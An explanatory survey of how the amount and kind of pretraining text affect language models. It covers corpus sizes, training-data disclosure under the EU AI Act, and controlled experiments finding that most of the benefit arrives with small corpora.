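# How the size and composition of pretraining text affect language models

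## What is a contextual language model, and how is the effect of its training text measured?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on nearby words. Its developers first run it over a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Then they apply it to tasks such as answering questions or writing code. The corpus for BERT, a widely used model Google released in 2018, contained about three billion words. By 2026 developers were reporting corpora thousands of times that size. Models improved greatly over those years, and much of the improvement is credited to the extra text. But developers also changed the kind of text, the design of the models and the amount of computation, so it is hard to tell how much the extra text contributed.

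### Static and contextual representations

Before 2018, most systems for language tasks started from static embeddings, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which represent each word with one fixed list of numbers in every sentence. GloVe gives "bank" the same numbers in "She sat on the bank and watched the river" and "She went to the bank to cash a cheque", blending the two senses. A contextual language model such as BERT computes new numbers for each sentence, so the first "bank" is close to "shore" and the second is close to "lender".

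Three such models came out in 2018: ELMo in February, OpenAI's GPT in June and BERT in October. Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) explain in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* that ELMo uses a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one token at a time, while GPT and BERT use the transformer, which processes the whole sequence at once.

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. In BERT's case, the training program hides some of the words, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. GPT-style models predict the next word from the words before it. When a GPT-style model reaches "bank" in the first sentence above, it can use only "She sat on the", because the river is mentioned later. In *Which \*BERT?*, a survey of these models, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) attribute BERT's advantage on tests of language understanding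 to its use of words on both sides. But next-word models can also generate text, and today's large chat models descend from them.

The finished model can be applied to a task through fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of one task, such as 8,500 sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, which changes the model's numbers. In prompting, the user writes the task into the input and the model continues the text without any change to its numbers. ELMo fits neither description well, because its users kept the pretrained network frozen and fed its output into a separate model for the task.

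The choice affects measurement because a score after fine-tuning reflects both the pretrained model and the skill of whoever fine-tuned it. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which a better fine-tuning method made a supposedly weaker model outperform stronger ones.

### Counting text, computation and error

A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of a word. Developers choose their own tokenizers, the rules for splitting text into tokens, so their token counts are not exactly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, says the model's training text contains 12.5 trillion tokens when split with the developers' own tokenizer, and more than 15 trillion with any of the others they tried.

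Unique tokens are the tokens in the corpus, each counted once. Training tokens are all the tokens the model reads, including repeats, and one full pass over the corpus is an epoch. A reported figure for "training data" may be either count, and the two can differ a lot. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, or 1.73 epochs.

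The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters, and their count is the model's size. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, follows approximately from size and training tokens:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for a token, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Say a model has 1 billion parameters and its corpus has 10 billion unique tokens. Two epochs make 20 billion training tokens, and the compute is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. For a real case, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters and read 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. That works out at about 1.1 × 10²⁴, nearly nine thousand times the toy example.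 (In a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, only some of the parameters act on each token: 23.4 billion out of 501.3 billion. The rule takes the smaller number.)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average penalty per token. This average is misleading when comparing models that split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits the 12-byte phrase "a river bank" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. In base-2 logarithms, the penalties are 2, 3 and 1 bits, which total 6 bits, or 2 per token. A second model splits the phrase into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Its total is also 6 bits, so it predicts the phrase equally well, but its loss per token is only 1 bit. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives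 both models the same score, 6/12 = 0.5 bits per byte.

Users care about downstream performance, which researchers measure with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with known answers. GLUE, the usual benchmark for the models of 2018 and 2019, combines nine datasets with between 634 and 393,000 training examples each. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, and the model must find the answer to each in a Wikipedia passage.

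Benchmark scores and loss do not always improve together. On many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, a small model scores no better than chance whatever its training corpus, so these tests cannot show which corpus is better. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measure the bits per byte that their small trial models assign to the correct answer, which can improve well before the models start getting answers right.

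### How large the corpora are

Early papers reported corpus sizes in words or gigabytes, while recent ones use tokens. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026), a comparison of small language models, converts bytes of prose to tokens at 0.24 tokens per byte. This ratio is approximate, since code and non-English text split into tokens differently, but it is accurate enough to show orders of magnitude. The table's estimates for BERT, RoBERTa and C4 use it.

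| Corpus | Year | Size as usually reported | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's | 2018 | 0.8 billion words | 1 billion |
| BERT's | 2018 | 3.3 billion words; 13 or 16 GB | 3 to 4 billion |
| RoBERTa's | 2019 | 160 GB | 40 billion |
| C4 | 2019 | 745 GB | 180 billion |
| Olmo 3's source pool | 2025 | 9.31 trillion tokens | 9.3 trillion |
| Machine-translated text in 36 languages | 2026 | 7.1 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion |

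Reported sizes differ even for the old, small corpora. BERT's developers reported 2.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 800 million from BooksCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books. Aßenmacher and Heumann give 985 million words for BooksCorpus and suppose that the difference comes from preprocessing. Xia and colleagues put BERT's text at 13 GB, while the developers of RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from Facebook, counted 16 GB for the same sources. C4 is a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most large text corpora now come.

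The last row is the corpus in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026). Its seven trillion tokens all derive from one sample of 155 million English documents, and some documents appear several times in the same language because the total includes each translation system's output separately. The corpus therefore holds far less distinct information than the same amount of separately written text.

### What a modern corpus contains

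Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers published both the pool of text they collected and the mix they trained on.

| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
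| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Wikipedia supplied about three quarters of the words in BERT's pretraining text. In the Olmo 3 mix, about three quarters of the tokens come from the web, and only about one in 2,400 comes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined.

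The web text is itself a small part of a larger collection. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, and pages in languages other than English, which together made up 84.6 percent of the total. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of other pages. After removing those and the near-copies, they had 9.7 billion documents.

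The columns also show that a model can train for one epoch on a mix and still read some text several times. The pool has 137 billion tokens of GitHub code and the mix has 409 billion, so the smaller Olmo 3 model, which trained for one epoch on the mix, read the average code token three times. It read the average token of mathematical web text between four and five times. The mix leaves out about two thirds of the web pages in the pool, but the web's token count falls by less than that, partly because the developers repeated the pages they rated highest, a choice they tested by experiment.

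### What developers disclose

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could draw up such a table for those companies' models. Since 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". It lists general kinds of content, from technical documentation to synthetic text, and names one public text dataset, Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range and adds datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face and some "acquired physical texts". Neither summary gives the share of the text that comes from each source or kind of content.

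Part of the vagueness is deliberate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the official template uses broad size ranges and limits the detail to protect trade secrets. The three ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. BERT's corpus and the Olmo 3 mix would both fall in the middle range. Maynard, a blogger who collects these summaries, points out that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in the top range along with an open model of three billion parameters.

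But the template does not account for all of it. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries. In August, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version, and that none lists the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had located 80 summaries and counted 46 models that should have one and apparently do not. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives Apertus, a Swiss model with public training data, an A and an A+.

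Companies have not become more open either. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) score companies out of 100 on what they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because they rewrote their indicators and added new companies between the two editions, but most of the companies they scored in both years lost points.

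Some companies disclose more. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and left out text written by language models. But outsiders still cannot retrain the model with, for example, half the books removed, because they would need the corpus itself. Downloadable parameters do not solve this problem. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that "open weights does not mean open data". The public evidence therefore comes mostly from the few projects that release their corpus, such as Olmo, Apertus and Stanford's Marin, and from academic experiments on small models. Only the developers of the largest commercial models can check whether the findings hold for those models.

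### What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

Suppose a team wants to know how doubling a corpus affects a model with 1 billion parameters. It trains one copy on 10 billion tokens and another on 20 billion, for one epoch each, and the second does better. But the second copy also used twice the compute, so the result does not show that the new text was necessary. The team could instead train both copies on 20 billion tokens, which means two epochs over the smaller corpus. Compute is then equal, and any difference comes from training on new text rather than repeating old text. Both experiments are valid, but the first measures what a developer gains by collecting more text and training on all of it, while the second measures the gain from new text at fixed compute. The two results can differ greatly.

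In either design, the team has to keep the architecture, parameter count, tokenizer, prediction task and evaluation method the same, and use a comparable learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters). The smaller corpus should be a random sample of the larger. Repeating each run also helps, because two runs on the same text will produce different scores.

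Comparisons between published models almost never meet these conditions. Often corpus size changes together with training length. RoBERTa's corpus was ten times the size of BERT's, but RoBERTa was also trained for longer. *What Survives a Loop?* lists three small models with similar problems. OPT was trained on 300 billion tokens from a corpus of about 180 billion, so much of the text was repeated. GPT-Neo was also trained on 300 billion tokens, but from a different corpus of 825 GiB. GPT-2's corpus was 40 GB, and OpenAI never disclosed how many tokens it was trained on, so the effect of its corpus can't be separated from the effect of its training length when it is compared with the other two.

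Size also tends to change together with source, because Wikipedia is limited and a developer who wants ten times more text has to get it elsewhere. XLNet, a 2019 rival to BERT, was trained on the Wikipedia and book text used for BERT, plus news archives and two web crawls. If XLNet performs better on news, the cause may be the larger amount of text or the addition of news.

The third confound is model design, which affects the well-known comparison between BERT and ELMo. BERT had about four times as much training text, but it also used a transformer instead of a recurrent network, trained on a different prediction task, and was fine-tuned as a whole. Aßenmacher and Heumann concluded in 2020 that the contributions of architecture, corpus and computing power could not be fully separated using the published results. XLNet's developers partly separated them by training six versions of their model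 at the size of the smaller BERT and on BERT's own text. They varied parts of the design, so differences among the six versions could not come from the corpus.

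## Did larger corpora increase the benefit of contextual language models?

Larger corpora increased the benefit, but only slightly beyond a few gigabytes. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams pretrained the same model on different amounts of text, and the small corpora already gave it most of its advantage over methods that use less compute. The teams used models that are tiny by today's standards and usually fine-tuned them, so the result does not apply directly to chat models.

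Here, the benefit of a pretrained contextual model means its score minus the score of a baseline that takes less compute to train. The baseline may be a small network that uses static embeddings, or a network trained from scratch, which starts from random numbers and learns only from the task's labelled examples. If BERT scores 85 on a task and a GloVe-based system scores 78, the benefit is 7 points.

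A larger pretraining corpus can raise only the contextual model's score, so any gain widens the gap between it and the non-contextual system. More labelled examples raise both scores but usually narrow the gap, because the non-contextual system starts with a lower score and has more room to improve.

### Experiments that changed the amount of text

In *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks*, Baevski, Edunov and colleagues (2019) trained copies of one 177-million-parameter model on samples of Common Crawl. Every copy received 600,000 parameter updates with identical settings, so the experiment measures the gain from new text at fixed compute. The table gives the average GLUE score and the scores on three of its tasks. The model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and whether one sentence follows from another in RTE and MNLI.

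| Common Crawl tokens | GLUE average | CoLA | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 562 million | 79.9 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 81.7 |
| 1.1 billion | 80.4 | 55.5 | 65.2 | 81.9 |
| 2.3 billion | 80.8 | 55.4 | 66.9 | 82.2 |
| 4.5 billion | 80.8 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 82.0 |
| 9 billion | 80.9 | 55.1 | 66.4 | 82.3 |
| 18 billion | 81.3 | 56.3 | 68.4 | 82.3 |

Pretraining on 32 times as much text raised the average score by 1.4 points, and CoLA and RTE account for more than four fifths of that gain. Both tasks have few labelled examples (8,500 and 2,500), which fits the idea that pretraining text matters most where labels are scarce. But MRPC, a paraphrase task with only 3,700 examples, got slightly worse. The RTE result is also less certain because its evaluation set has fewer than 300 questions, so a five-point gain is about 14 more correct answers.

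The same team also varied the prediction task while keeping the corpus at 9 billion tokens. Predicting each word from the words on both sides gave an average of 80.9, and predicting the next word separately in each direction gave 79.3. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of increasing the corpus from 562 million to 18 billion tokens.

The kind of text mattered more than the amount. The model trained on 4.5 billion tokens of news averaged 77.3, well below the one trained on an eighth as much text from Common Crawl. Baevski and colleagues think this is probably because their news corpus consisted of single sentences, averaging 23 words, while the Common Crawl examples were passages of about 50 words. Training on isolated sentences doesn't teach a model to relate one sentence to the next. On RTE, which requires this skill, the news model scored 11.5 points lower than the Common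 Crawl model trained on the same amount of text.

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on a larger model of 355 million parameters. They trained it first on BERT's sources, then on ten times as much text for the same number of updates, and then for longer.

| Model | Text | Updates | Training tokens, roughly | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 13 GB | 1 million (small batches) | 43 billion | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
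| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 100,000 | 420 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 100,000 | 420 billion | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 300,000 | 1.3 trillion | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 500,000 | 2.1 trillion | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

(The token counts for RoBERTa multiply updates by about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens each. BERT's comes from the training schedule in *What Survives a Loop?* SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive.)

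Training RoBERTa on ten times as much text raised its scores by 0.3 or 0.4 points on each task, while training it five times longer raised them by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The largest gain, from BERT to the first RoBERTa run, came with almost no new text, but that run used an improved training procedure and about ten times as many training tokens.

Liu and colleagues did not report a run of 500,000 updates on the original 16 GB, so nobody can tell whether the later gains needed the larger corpus or would have come from more passes over the small one. The shorter run on the 16 GB had already made about 110 passes, so more may have added little, but that is a guess. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed the size and variety of the corpus together, since the added text was news, stories and web pages linked from Reddit.

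Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) avoided that problem in *CamemBERT*. They trained French models with 110 million parameters for 100,000 updates each, either on a 138 GB extract of Common Crawl or on a random 4 GB sample of that extract. The sample contains about a billion tokens, so training on it took about 400 passes.

| Pretraining text | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing | Named entities | Inference (XNLI) |
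|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Wikipedia, 4 GB | 97.45 | 88.75 | 89.86 | 78.32 |
| Common Crawl sample, 4 GB | 97.71 | 89.87 | 90.65 | 81.88 |
| Common Crawl, 138 GB | 97.79 | 89.88 | 91.55 | 81.55 |

The only sizeable gain from the other 134 GB was 0.9 points on recognising named entities (the names of people, places and organisations). Martin and colleagues suggest that the larger corpus helps there because it contains more names. However, the gain disappeared when they froze the pretrained model and fed its output to a separate network. The 4 GB version then scored 91.90 and the 138 GB version 91.83. Replacing Wikipedia with the same amount of web text helped more, adding 3.6 points on XNLI, a test like MNLI.

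Each model was pretrained only once, so differences of a few tenths could be chance. The models also still seemed to be improving when training stopped, so with more updates the larger corpus might have produced better results than the smaller one.

Micheli, d'Hoffschmidt and Fleuret (2020), in *On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models*, measured the benefit of pretraining on corpora as small as 10 megabytes. They pretrained a French model with 17 million parameters for 200,000 updates on each of six samples and fine-tuned it on a French equivalent of SQuAD. They also trained the same network without pretraining, so the benefit of pretraining can be calculated for each sample. The score is F1, which here measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one.

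| Pretraining text | F1 | Gap over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | n/a |
| 10 MB | 58.2 | 40.4 |
| 100 MB | 68.5 | 50.7 |
| 500 MB | 69.5 | 51.7 |
| 1 GB | 69.4 | 51.6 |
| 2 GB | 71.0 | 53.2 |
| 4 GB | 69.8 | 52.0 |

The gap with 10 MB of text was 78 percent as large as with 4 GB, and with 100 MB it was 98 percent as large. A model this small may have been unable to use more text. The 110-million-parameter CamemBERT scores 88 on the same task, so the task left plenty of room for improvement. Micheli and colleagues also trained for 300,000 updates on the 2 GB sample, which lowered the pretraining loss but did not change the F1 score.

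All four teams compared corpora at a fixed number of updates. RoBERTa's last two runs suggest that adding text and training longer helps more than adding text alone.

### How the gap depends on labelled examples

In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with GloVe and with random embeddings. For each task, they fed the three sets of frozen embeddings into the same kind of small network. With all the labelled examples, GloVe came within 10 points of BERT on 11 of the 15 tasks. It was 2.7 points behind on named entities and 0.9 behind on one of the sentiment tasks, but 12 behind on MNLI, 20 behind on a test of sentence similarity, and 40 behind on CoLA.

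Arora and colleagues also measured the gap in labelled examples, by cutting BERT's training set to a quarter, a sixteenth and so on until GloVe, trained on the full set, caught up. On 11 of the 15 tasks, the smallest training set with which BERT still led was a sixteenth of the full set or larger. They summarise this as static embeddings matching BERT when given 1 to 16 times as much labelled data, which slightly understates how much GloVe needed. On MNLI, for instance, BERT was still ahead with a sixteenth of the examples and fell behind only at a sixty-fourth, so GloVe needed between 16 and 64 times as many.

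Freezing BERT also made its lead over GloVe smaller than it would be in practice. The frozen BERT scored 78.8 on MNLI, while a fine-tuned BERT of the same size scores about 84, which would put GloVe closer to 18 points behind than 12.

Arora and colleagues split the named-entity and sentiment datasets by how complicated the sentence structure was and how ambiguous the words were. ("Washington" is ambiguous because it can be a person, a place or an organisation.) BERT's lead over GloVe was larger on the harder half in 11 of 14 comparisons. Words that never appeared in the labelled examples made little difference to that lead, probably because GloVe had also learned representations for them in pretraining.

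Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020), in *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, raised the number of labelled examples into the millions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, from scratch to predict a review's star rating from its text. They used 6.7 million Yelp reviews and two sets of Amazon reviews, with 11.9 and 18.6 million. RoBERTa's lead on the Yelp reviews fell from 9.1 points with 1 percent of the reviews to 2.5 points with 90 percent. On the Amazon reviews, its lead fell from nearly 5 points to 1.3.

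Wang and colleagues report that the gap shrinks to within 1 percent, but this holds only for the Amazon reviews, and only for an LSTM that was itself partly pretrained because it started with RoBERTa's token embeddings. On Yelp, even that LSTM remained 1.7 points behind.

The same results show how many labels pretraining can replace. RoBERTa reached 76.4 percent accuracy on Yelp with about 60,000 labelled reviews, while the LSTM trained from scratch needed about 6 million. For most tasks nobody has millions of labelled examples, but an organisation that does may reasonably choose the LSTM, which ran at least 20 times faster.

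### Pretraining on the task's own text

The experiments so far suggest that a small corpus provides most of the benefit. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, took this further and removed the outside corpus altogether. They pretrained a 14-million-parameter model called ELECTRA-small on nothing but the text of a task's own training examples, without the labels. Then they fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels. They compared it with the released ELECTRA-small, pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and calculated the share of the benefit it recovered:

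share = (own-text score − from-scratch score) / (large-corpus score − from-scratch score)

Across ten classification datasets, the average share was 104 percent, so pretraining on the task's own text worked about as well as pretraining on the large corpus. It did better on seven of the ten, although the large corpus had between 10 and 500 times as much text. The table shows five of the datasets.

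| Task | Size of its text | From scratch | Own text | Wikipedia sample of equal size | Large corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 139 MB | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Discovery (linking word between sentences) | 293 MB | 17.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| Amazon Polarity (positive or negative review) | 1.4 GB | 93.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 | 96.1 |

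This result is the strongest challenge to the idea that contextual models succeed because of huge corpora. But a task's own text differs from the large corpus in relevance as well as size. Pretraining on news items, for example, may help a model classify news items. The Wikipedia samples are a better test of size alone, because they are small and have no special connection to the task. By the same formula, they recovered an average of about 85 percent of the benefit over the ten datasets, with a range from 55 to 113 percent.

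Krishna and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help without providing knowledge from a large body of text, either because the prediction task itself teaches useful habits or because it just leaves the parameters in a state from which fine-tuning works better. The PAWS result fits the second explanation well. The model did no better than chance when trained from scratch, but scored about 97 after any of the three kinds of pretraining.

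However, this measure uses a very poor baseline, a transformer trained from scratch, so almost any pretraining recovers a large share of the gap. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the experiment with a RoBERTa model of 110 million parameters, the from-scratch version scored 31.8 on MNLI, which is below the one in three expected from guessing. Pretraining on the task's own text raised the score to 75.1, which was 88 percent of the gain from the large corpus, whose score was 80.9. If the baseline is instead the GloVe system in Arora and colleagues' experiments, which scored about 67 on MNLI, the share falls to roughly 59 percent. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different setups, but the lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between real alternatives.

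The share was also lower on tasks with more complicated outputs. For RoBERTa, it was 78 percent on SQuAD, 41 percent on SWAG (choosing a plausible continuation of a scene) and 40 percent on named entity recognition.

Pretraining on the large corpus evidently changed what ELECTRA learned, even where it changed the average score little. When the own-text and large-corpus versions were compared on MNLI, exactly one of the two was correct on 14.8 percent of the questions. For two fine-tuned copies of the same version, the figure was 6 to 7 percent.

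Krishna and colleagues then fine-tuned the ten own-text models on GLUE. Corpus size predicted the results poorly. The model pretrained on 1.4 GB of Amazon reviews had the lowest score, 66.1, while the one pretrained on 461 MB of answers from an online forum scored 79.5, about the same as the released model's 79.4. The model pretrained on 65 MB of MNLI text scored 78.3, but it had an advantage because MNLI is part of GLUE.

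These results apply to small models, a 16 GB comparison corpus and tasks with many training examples. They provide little evidence about prompting, where there may be no training examples to pretrain on. Krishna and colleagues themselves point to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as evidence that large corpora do supply knowledge, because it could perform tasks without being fine-tuned for them.

### Why published models could not be ranked by corpus

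Despite their small effects in controlled experiments, larger corpora got so much credit partly because the leading models of 2019 had much more training text than BERT. Aßenmacher and Heumann list the models' resources alongside their GLUE results, with the smaller BERT model as the reference.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | GLUE leaderboard, difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.1 times | under 0.5 times | −5.5 |
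| BERT-large | 3.1 times | the same | +2.2 |
| XLNet-large | 3.1 times | 9.7 times | +10.1 |
| RoBERTa | 3.3 times | 12.3 times | +10.2 |
| ALBERT | 2.1 times | 1.2 times | +11.1 |

The last row weakens what would otherwise look like good evidence for larger corpora. ALBERT, another Google model from 2019, came first with a tenth of RoBERTa's text. The models also differed in computation, and Aßenmacher and Heumann estimate that XLNet-large took 5 to 12 times as much as BERT-large.

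The leaderboard also exaggerated the differences. The entries for XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, while the BERT entries were single models. XLNet led BERT-large by 7.9 points on the leaderboard but by only 3.4 when Aßenmacher and Heumann compared single models. Among single models, RoBERTa beat BERT-large by 5.2 points, or by 3.8 when RoBERTa was trained only on Wikipedia and books. At most 1.4 points of RoBERTa's lead could therefore come from its extra text.

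Aßenmacher and Heumann proposed a standard pretraining corpus, but researchers did not settle on one. Five years later, *Seq vs Seq* (2025) made the same criticism of comparisons between BERT-style and GPT-style models, because the models still differed in size, architecture, training recipe and pretraining text at once.

### Later studies of BERT-style models

BERT-style encoders are still widely used for search and classification because they take little compute to run. ModernBERT, released in 2024, appeared to beat the older DeBERTaV3, but its developers did not disclose its training text. To compare the two designs on the same text, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained a French ModernBERT on the 275-billion-token corpus used for an existing French DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 did better on every task, even though it made one pass over the corpus and ModernBERT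 made more than three.

A second ModernBERT was trained on a new corpus of a trillion tokens, filtered for quality and stripped of duplicates. Both ModernBERTs processed a trillion tokens during training.

| Model | Unique tokens | Question answering (F1) | Named entities | Inference (XNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, original corpus | 275 billion | 81.3 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| ModernBERT, filtered corpus | 1 trillion | 81.1 | 91.8 | 83.7 |
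| DeBERTaV3, original corpus | 275 billion | 83.0 | 93.4 | 84.8 |

The model trained on the filtered corpus reached its plateau earlier, but its final scores hardly changed. None of the differences between the two ModernBERTs is much larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. The faster learning could come from the filtering, the extra text or both, because the filtered corpus also had more than three times as many unique tokens, though Antoun and colleagues describe the result as one about data quality. The final scores are easier to interpret, since neither change improved them much. Antoun and colleagues suggest that either these models gain little from more data beyond a certain point or the French benchmarks are too easy to show an improvement.

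Fine-tuning may hide some differences between corpora. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compares French ModernBERTs pretrained on text selected for its diversity with others pretrained on randomly selected text. The models pretrained on diverse text did better on two tasks, but only when the encoder stayed frozen. This advantage disappeared with larger corpora.

The longest training runs are in *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026), which trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned copies saved along the way. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, about as many as in RoBERTa's longest run, and search performance was flat from the first measurement at 275 billion, although the pretraining loss kept falling. These counts are of training tokens, and *UltraBERT* did not vary the corpus, so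 the experiment shows a limit to longer training but does not isolate the effect of new text. Changing the training method still helped after the scores had levelled off. Hiding 6 percent of the tokens instead of 30 percent raised the 150-million-parameter model's GLUE average from 88.3 to 89.5.

Park and colleagues also compared their larger encoder with SmolLM2, a GPT-style model with 1.7 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They fine-tuned saved copies of both models to answer multiple-choice questions. With more training tokens, the encoder's accuracy levelled off, as it had on GLUE, while SmolLM2's continued to rise.

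## Which abilities need a large corpus, and which do not?

Language models learn most grammar from 10 to 100 million words. They need far more text to learn facts and common sense, and the most to learn rare facts. An average benchmark score doesn't show this difference because it combines questions about grammar with questions that require knowledge of the world.

### The MiniBERTa learning curves

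*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) measured several abilities separately. The researchers tested 12 versions of RoBERTa called MiniBERTas, three for each of four corpus sizes: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The training text was a random sample of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the released RoBERTa-base, whose corpus has about 30 billion words, and three copies with random parameters as a baseline.

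| Test | What it measures | When scores improved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier probing | Whether a small classifier can read features such as parts of speech from the frozen model | 90% of the possible gain came with under 20 million words |
| Description length | The same features, but also how hard they are to extract | Mostly before 100 million |
| BLiMP | Whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability | Mostly between 1 and 100 million |
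| LAMA | Whether the model can fill in the missing word of a factual statement | Fastest after 100 million |
| SuperGLUE (five tasks) | Language understanding after fine-tuning | Fastest after 1 billion, and still rising at 30 billion |

For each test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

score = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α·n^β)

Here n is the number of words in the corpus, P₀ is the score without pretraining, and P∞ is the score the curve approaches as the corpus grows. The fitted parameters α and β determine where the curve rises and how steeply. With no text, the exponential term equals 1 and the score is P₀. A model has made 90 percent of the possible gain when that term falls to 0.1, which happens when α·n^β is about 2.3. Each curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that the tests could be compared on one graph.

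The rescaled scores don't show how many points each gain is worth. The SuperGLUE ceiling is also uncertain because scores were still rising at the largest corpus, so the ceiling had to be extrapolated from the fit.

The BLiMP results are easier to interpret because they are plain accuracies. With 100 million words, the models came within 9 points of human accuracy, and all the text beyond that added only 6 points. Most of the gain on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, came between 1 and 10 million words. The models needed up to 100 million words to learn sentences like "What did she say he bought?", where a question word is far from its usual position. Even RoBERTa-base never learned some contrasts between quantifiers, such as the one between "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is fine, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which sounds wrong.

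Models needed much more pretraining text for one of the probing tasks than for the others. In this task, the model must identify which noun a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle the question. Scores rose clearly only between 1 and 30 billion words, but the dataset is small and its results are noisy.

A model may also need more text to use grammar than to represent it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RoBERTa could extract many grammatical features after little pretraining, but needed billions of words before it relied on them more than on superficial cues when generalising.

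The evidence about grammar is stronger than the evidence about SuperGLUE. The MiniBERTas differ in model size as well as corpus size, and training length varied too, because each run ended when its predictions on held-out text stopped improving. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, so the source of the text changed at the step where SuperGLUE scores rose fastest. In experiments on Google's T5 model that kept training length fixed, about 500 million tokens of text gave SuperGLUE scores similar to those from 34 billion. That fits the small gains other teams found at a fixed number of updates.

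*How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), a second study of the MiniBERTas, reached a similar result on grammar. Models with less pretraining text did as well as or better than those with more on three of six sets of syntax tests.

### What models learn from 100 million words

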